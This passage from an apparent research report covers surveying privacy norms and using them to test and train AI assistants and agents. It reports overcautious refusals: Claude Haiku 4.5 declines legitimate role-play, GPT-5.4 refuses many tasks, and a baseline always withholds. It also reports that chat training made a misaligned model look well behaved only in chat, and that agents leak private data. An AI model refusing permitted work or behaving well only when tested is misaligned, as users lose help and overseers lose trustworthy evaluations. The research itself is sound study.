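| Manager, to help while Ruth is ill | Not mentioned | 65% (58–72) | 95% (92–98) | Ask Ruth |
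| Close friend, to help while Ruth is ill | Not mentioned | 83% (78–88) | 85% (80–90) | Ask Ruth |
| Coworker, out of curiosity | Not mentioned | 12% (7–17) | 18% (13–23) | Refuse |

The assistant asks Ruth in the second and third rows for different reasons. Employees and managers disagree about the manager, and more answers would probably not change that. They seem to agree about the close friend, so a larger survey might allow the assistant to share without asking.

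Response error can keep observed approval below 95% even when everyone really approves. A very high threshold may therefore be impossible to reach, in which case the assistant would always ask.

The method also treats the share of respondents who approve as the chance that sharing is acceptable. This assumption fails if the people who would be harmed are a small part of the sample, or if the majority is wrong. No survey of approval can supply the values of D, R and A, so the company has to estimate them, perhaps from complaints and interviews. It should publish the estimates so that others can challenge them.

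### How AI developers have used public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train an AI model. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 US adults voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

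Moderators reduced the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or unsuitable for training. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. That reason would not apply to an AI agent that can send email.

The researchers then divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

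score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. They chose this cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, so that the two would be comparable; they did not base it on harm. The table compares this cut-off with a rule that requires 80% approval in each group, leaving aside sampling error.

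| Group A | Group B | Average | Score | Passes 0.723 | Passes 80% in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 65% | 80% | 0.62 | No | No |
| 98% | 75% | 86.5% | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| 82% | 82% | 82% | 0.67 | No | Yes |

Both rules reject the statement approved by 95% of one group and 65% of the other. But with the score, very strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other. The score also falls as the number of groups grows. If 90% of each of five groups approved, the score would be only 0.59, so developers would need a different cut-off.

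Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, describes how staff turned the statements into training principles by merging similar ones and rewriting them in the form "Choose the response that is more X". For instance, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on tests of language and maths. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles.

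People can agree on general statements without agreeing on what an AI should do in a particular case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists contradictory proposals from the experiment, including that AI should "always be intensely honest" and "always take people's feelings into account". Many people could agree with both, but the two conflict when an honest answer would hurt someone. Anthis and colleagues saw a similar problem when AI agents representing simulated people drafted policy statements. The agents agreed at the earliest possible round, so the researchers had them divide a fixed budget instead, which forced trade-offs.

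OpenAI's 2025 consultation asked about specific cases, which makes it closer to a vignette survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement about replies, so it cannot be compared with an 80% approval threshold for a rule.

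OpenAI then looked for rules that would reduce the remaining disagreement. In one approach, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed changes and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

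Company staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the proposals that OpenAI did not adopt included allowing tailored political content and erotica. Staff considered public approval alongside safety policy and risks that participants could not see in a single conversation.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the participants' reasons. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers published the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary, while others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion, so it gives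 an AI system no guidance on that disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

Developers still make the final decisions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses a process resembling a vote. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules that users cannot override and defaults that they can, and OpenAI staff approve both. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current document for Anthropic's models, credits company staff, external reviewers and several Claude models as contributors.

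OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant. Ruth's researchers could avoid this problem by showing a new sample each proposed rule with a few cases it would decide, including one where the result seems wrong. They could also adapt the two questions in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), where participants say which of two AI constitutions they personally prefer and then which would be better for governing AI behaviour in the United States. If people want a rule for their own assistant but not for everyone's, the company could offer it as an optional setting and keep a more cautious default.

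## Testing and training AI models on the results

Ruth's researchers can use their estimates to test whether an AI model acts as respondents think it should, or to train a model to do so. They need separate data for testing and training, because a model can do well on questions it was trained on without having learned anything that applies to other questions.

### Building the test

As with their statistical models, the researchers should set aside whole contexts for testing rather than scattered vignettes. They could hold out 12 of the 60 combinations of role, relationship and purpose, along with the 144 vignettes those 12 contain. Otherwise, a model that has learned that a curious coworker shouldn't hear about Ruth's medicine could easily guess that the coworker shouldn't hear about her savings either. The researchers should also keep the test vignettes off the internet, because developers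 train models on web pages.

Wrong disclosures and wrong refusals need separate scores. Suppose the test has 100 contexts, and the assistant should withhold the information in 60 of them and share it in 40. These are invented results for three models:

| Model | Wrong disclosures | Wrong refusals | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always withholds | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% |
| Always shares | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% |
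| Judges each case | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 60% |

The first and third models have the same overall score, but the first would never tell Ruth's doctor anything.

An agent can also avoid leaking information by refusing the whole task. *Capable but Careless* tested fifteen agents that operate a computer for a user. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of cases and refused only 1.7% of tasks, so it leaked in about 14% of the tasks it attempted (13.7 / 0.983). GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused so often.

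### Scoring predictions when people disagree

Some models only have to predict what people will say. Researchers can have these models predict the share of respondents who approve of a disclosure, then compare this prediction with individual answers, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. This is better than labeling a disclosure "acceptable" because 70% approve and marking any other answer wrong.

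| Predicted approval | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the true share. Absolute error is lower for the model that ignores the minority and predicts 1, so it is the wrong measure here. With the 80% threshold for sharing Ruth's appointments, an assistant that predicted 0.7 would ask her first, while one that predicted 1 would share them without asking.

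Researchers also need to know how often people agree with each other, because disagreement limits how many respondents a model can match. In this example, two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and no single yes-or-no answer can match more than 70% of respondents. A model that matches 68% of them is therefore close to the maximum.

### From questions to actions

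ConfAIde, a test from 2023, reused Martin and Nissenbaum's vignettes to question language models about privacy. It also included tasks in which a model could reveal information in its own replies. According to *CIDER*, the six models it tested often failed to prevent inappropriate disclosures.

*PrivacyLens* (2024) tests models on their actions as well as their answers to questions. An agent receives a user's request and the results of earlier steps, such as messages it has read, and must then take the final action, such as sending an email. Researchers check whether that action reveals anything it shouldn't. They found that models could recognise a general privacy norm and still break it when they acted.

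Newer systems do better on this test. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a method for tracking information and weighing the consequences of sharing it. The method passed 75.5% of the PrivacyLens cases under automatic scoring, and 86% after the researchers re-checked the apparent failures. The researchers call tests of a single action "useful sanity checks" that miss what happens over many steps, for example when an agent reuses information from one task in another. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* similarly reports substantially higher risks when fixed tests were turned into live environments.

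Repetition also makes leaks more likely. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. They reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different details each time. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks. Agents built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 generally completed the tasks and leaked relatively little information. Those built on Gemini 3.1 to 3.8, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often leaked much more, even though they completed about as many tasks. Leakage also depended on the agent framework, the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's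 own framework. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular framework. Researchers should also run each task several times.

### Four kinds of request

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, built a test that catches models that always withhold or always share. Two characters played by language models exchange messages. One holds private information, such as a home address or bank account number, and the other tries to get it. The scenarios come in four types, which the researchers illustrate with an online purchase:

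| Type | Who asks for the buyer's address | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| I | Another shopper, while they compare laptops | Withhold |
| II | A shopper who works for a courier firm, in the same conversation | Withhold |
| III | The shop's marketing team, after a purchase that needs delivery | Withhold |
| IV | The shop's delivery team, after the purchase | Share |

A character that always withholds is right in every conversation except those of Type IV. If the four types were equally common, it would score 75% overall, so the researchers report each type separately.

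With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the characters, the holder withheld the information in every Type I conversation and shared it in every Type IV conversation. The holder shared it more often in Type III than in Type II. All four models compared shared information properly in Type IV but gave it to the wrong person in Type III. In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman that he could prove his identity only through a portal that required her Social Security number. She questioned him several times and then gave it to him.

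Holders given memories of being sceptical disclosed information less often, but some also refused people entitled to it. A fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to play the characters at all, even when a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

The researchers decided the right answers themselves. Most people would probably agree with them about the scammer, but some might not mind the shop's own marketing team having their address. The scenarios also differ in many details besides the two that define the types, so the results don't show exactly why Type III is harder. A factorial vignette survey could vary whether the task needs the information and whether the asker is entitled to it, and use respondents' judgements as the right answers.

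### Predicting one person's answers

*CIDER* tests whether a model can predict what a particular person will accept, whereas the tests described above have one right answer for everyone. Its dataset contains the 14,850 yes-or-no answers from the experiment in which 169 people each saw about ten of 60 scenarios and judged nine versions of a message in each one.

Models first saw a person's answers to up to six scenarios, each with all nine versions, and then predicted the person's nine answers to a new one. Six examples therefore gave a model 54 answers to learn from. These are the percentages of correct predictions for three of the twelve models:

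| Model | No examples | One | Six | Six, without the text of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 61.8 |

In the last column, the examples showed only how detailed and identifiable each message was. The message text helped the larger models, but the small one did slightly better without it.

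The participants' overall answers put these scores in perspective. A simple rule that gave the most common answer for each of the nine kinds of version, whatever the scenario, would be right about 62% of the time. That is as good as GPT-5.4 without examples. Since two participants agreed on only 59% of answers, even someone who knew the most common answer to every question could be right at most about 71% of the time:

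(1 + √(2 × 0.59 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.71

With six examples, GPT-5.4 therefore predicts individuals slightly better than the best possible set of shared answers would. It could probably improve further. A perfect model would be right about 87% of the time if participants were as consistent as the people who repeated political choices, but this experiment didn't measure consistency, because nobody answered the same question twice.

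After learning from a person's answers, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer wrong predictions of both "yes" and "no" for all nine versions. Some models relied on general norms even when these conflicted with the person's answers. For example, one participant accepted every message in which a coach told a friend about an athlete's medical problem, but GPT-5.4 predicted that the participant would reject them all because they involved professional confidentiality.

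GPT-5.4's personal predictions did at least as well as the average answer of other participants in 72% of cases, and at least as well as a "norm" of rejecting every message in 83%. The first comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used absolute error, which favours yes-or-no predictions over averages, and because each average came from only about four other people. The second is also weaker than it looks because participants accepted half of the messages, so rejecting everything was not a measured norm.

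### A shared norm or personal settings?

A person's answers to two different scenarios matched in 64% of cases, compared with 59% for two people judging the same scenario. This comparison may overstate how much personal settings matter relative to shared norms, because all 60 scenarios came from a collection of norm violations and few involved clearly acceptable disclosures, on which people would agree. The question was also about comfort, which varies more from person to person than judgments about a shared norm should.

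Models seem to predict a group's view more easily than an individual's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people and 13 models rated the privacy of 250 texts. The paper concludes that models can approximate the overall human view but are limited where the judgement is personal. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* argues that general norms alone are ineffective for agents that make personal decisions.

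An assistant could combine the two approaches by starting from the shared norm and then learning from Ruth's answers that she doesn't mind friends seeing her calendar. But this works only for information about Ruth, since she cannot consent for other people.

### Four ways to use survey results in training

Suppose 70% of respondents think that an assistant may tell a close friend about Ruth's appointments. Developers could use this result in several forms:

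| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Written rule | "Ask the user before you tell a friend about her appointments." |
| Reward | The model gains a point for asking Ruth and loses one for telling the friend |
| Preference pair | A reply that asks Ruth first, labelled as better than one that lists her appointments |
| Soft label | A target of 0.7 for the question "Is it acceptable to tell the friend?" |

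A written rule is easy to inspect and can also be the basis for a reward in training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used such rewards to train models to comply with established safety and privacy standards. The same method could use a published set of survey-based rules instead.

Preference pairs record which reply is better but usually leave out why. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) includes the reasons. Its reward is based on judgements from people who read real responses by agents, marked what the agent had leaked or wrongly left out, compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. Of the existing methods, it is the closest to training on a vignette survey. *PrivacyAlign* criticises earlier training for checking only whether a response contained items from a list written by a language model.

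Soft labels preserve disagreement, but they are better suited to a model that predicts approval than to one that acts. An assistant trained to share with a probability of 0.7 would tell the friend about Ruth's appointments seven times out of ten, at random. Developers should instead train a separate model to predict approval and have the assistant share only when the prediction meets a set threshold.

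### What training for contextual integrity has achieved

The main experiments so far have used artificial labels. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, wrote about 700 synthetic examples with a computer. In each, a model has to complete a task with some details it may share and some it should withhold. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those with a high reward. The reward is:

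reward = share of allowed details included − share of disallowed details included

A response with three of four allowed details and one of two disallowed details scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A response that includes every detail scores 0, as does one that includes none. Lan et al. report that the method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance, and that the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

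*It Takes Two* (2026) repeated this training on seven small models and compared it with a new method, in which the model writes reasons why each detail should or shouldn't appear. One copy of the model is then given the reasons for sharing, and another is given the reasons for withholding. Training pushes the model towards responses that both copies give a high probability.

Both methods made all seven models better at withholding disallowed details. The effect on usefulness was mixed, as the percentage of responses with the details the task needed shows:

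| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53 | 78 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 | 63 | 68 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68 | 61 | 62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 68 | 59 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 68 | 69 |

Usefulness fell in the four models that had started highest. The researchers emphasise that their method preserves usefulness, but this is true of only some models. Even after this training, the models included what was needed and withheld the rest in only 44% to 66% of responses.

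When the researchers replaced the written reasons with plain lists of allowed and disallowed details, Qwen3-4B's share of fully correct responses fell from 57% to 45%. Asking some survey respondents to explain their ratings might therefore provide better training data than collecting ratings alone, although the reasons in this experiment came from the model.

Other training has had similarly mixed effects. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained agents to decide when to use a tool and when to refuse, and tested them on PrivacyLens, which was not used in training. Qwen2.5's leakage fell from 32% to 26%, and its helpfulness rose from 1.79 to 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. Phi-4's leakage fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.61 to 2.27. Among Phi-4's helpful responses, leakage hardly changed (42% to 41%), so most of its apparent improvement came with a loss of helpfulness.

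None of these results shows how well training on human norms would work. *It Takes Two* defines the allowed details as the minimum needed for the task. People often accept more than that, for example when an assistant adds a reason to an apology so that it doesn't sound rude. Survey data could teach a model which details people accept beyond the minimum.

### Noisy labels and familiar wording

Survey labels have errors that synthetic labels lack. Suppose 60% of the population approves of an act and ten respondents judge it. There is about a 17% chance that most of them will disapprove and a 20% chance that they will split evenly. A developer who used the majority answer as the label would often train the model on the wrong answer or have to choose a label at random. Partially pooled estimates reduce this problem. Developers can also give less weight to contexts with wide intervals and leave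 out those where people's answers changed too much when researchers repeated the question.

A model may also learn the wording of the vignettes instead of the norm. Every vignette about Ruth follows one template, and a third of them say that she has asked the AI to keep the information private. A model could learn to withhold the information whenever it sees that sentence, then miss the same request in a text message that says "don't tell anyone at work". The researchers can check for this by rewriting the held-out vignettes as emails or chats, with other names and the details in a different order. If the model's score is much lower on the rewritten vignettes, it has probably learned the template.

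The rewritten vignettes must still contain the details that matter. Yi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, used models' explanations of their decisions to find out what a scenario left unclear. Filling in the missing context made the decisions more accurate and less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

### Judging correctly but acting otherwise

A model that rates every vignette as respondents do may still act differently as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to short scenarios are poor evidence of what agents will do. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They describe four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent, which would look like this in Ruth's case:

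- **Input.** An agent may have to work out from 40 emails and a calendar what a vignette simply states.
- **Output.** A vignette offers a choice between acceptable and unacceptable. An agent can write anything, and might reveal the medicine in an attachment without ever considering whether to share it.
- **Interaction.** A vignette ends after one answer. A real manager can reply, insist or give a new reason.
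- **Internal processing.** The scaffold may make the model plan, pursue a goal and retrieve memories, all of which can change what it does.

In some experiments, models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. So a developer who trains a model on judgements about vignettes can't assume that an agent built on it will follow those judgements, especially since other companies may put the model in scaffolds the developer has never seen.

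Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and some improvements do carry over. In *It Takes Two*, reinforcement learning on simple assistant tasks reduced leakage on PrivacyLens in six of the seven models, but the gains were smaller than on the simple tasks. Training raised the share of simple tasks in which Qwen2.5-7B withheld all disallowed details from 35% to 74%, while its leakage on PrivacyLens fell only from 47% to 40%.

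Ruth's researchers should turn some held-out vignettes into simulated situations with an inbox, a calendar and a manager who sends follow-up messages. They could then compare the agent's actions with its ratings of the matching vignettes. If the agent rates a disclosure as unacceptable but makes it anyway, adding more vignettes to the training data is unlikely to help, because its ratings already reflect the norm.

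### Learning norms by watching

A rival approach would have AI agents learn rules by observation instead of from surveys. People who join a new workplace learn many of its rules by watching colleagues and noticing who gets told off. An AI agent that could do the same would pick up local rules that no survey covers and notice when they changed.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple simulated world. A newcomer enters a place such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten characters follow a hidden rule, such as using only one door or queuing in a zigzag. The rules are arbitrary, so a model can't have learned them in training. When a character breaks the rule, a red X appears on that character for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

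| Newcomer | Completed the task without breaking the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0 |

The tasks were easy, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals. Learning the rule was hard, as GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 44.0% to 90.7% shows. The human figure comes from 50 participants and half of the rules. It uses the best result for each rule, so a typical person would do worse.

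Models learned mainly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others obey. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol held on to a false rule while other characters broke it 173 times without punishment, and gave it up only after its own next mistake. Training a small model on related rules raised its success on new ones from 0% to 13.7%, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

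This is a poor way to learn about privacy, because an assistant that discovers a norm by breaking it has already told someone about Ruth's medicine. People's reactions are also less informative than a red X, since people often don't complain about unwelcome disclosures.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent new to a group can learn the group's hidden rule when violations are punished without explanation. The newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with other AI agents, which share their reasoning only if its messages follow the rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier discussions rarely learned the rule. Adding a component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's messages helped, but results varied widely with the type of rule and the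 model.

The researchers then gave individual agents irrelevant habits, such as using a particular symbol. The newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. They kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When messages were limited to 200 words and the habits included opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

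Li and colleagues found less confusion in a similar check. They added an irrelevant behaviour to eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, and the model still had perfect results on six and never mistook the behaviour for the rule. The red X marked exactly which actions broke the rules, so clear feedback, which offices seldom provide, may matter as much as the model's ability.

### What surveys could still supply

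Agents follow norms much better when told exactly what the norms are, and a survey can supply this information before an agent makes its first mistake. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 550 simulated everyday scenes, where they had to plan tasks such as crossing a road or fetching an object. Without guidance, the models achieved the goal in 67.4% of cases but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. A general reminder, such as to consider traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the exact rule improved it further.

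However, a large collection of norms is not enough. Zhao and colleagues found that giving one model the five most relevant entries from a list of 150,000 general norms helped less than describing the important objects and where they were. The model's errors seem to have come more from missing what mattered in the scene than from lacking the right norm. The factors in a vignette survey could also help with this problem, because they identify what an assistant should check before it answers, such as who is asking, why, and what the user has said about sharing.

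Survey results can also stop an assistant from copying common behaviour that most people disapprove of, such as office gossip about sick leave.

The assistant can then correct the survey's estimate for a particular group by observing how its members react. It could start with the survey's estimate, treat each clear reaction from Ruth's colleagues as a new rating, and use partial pooling to combine these ratings with the estimate.
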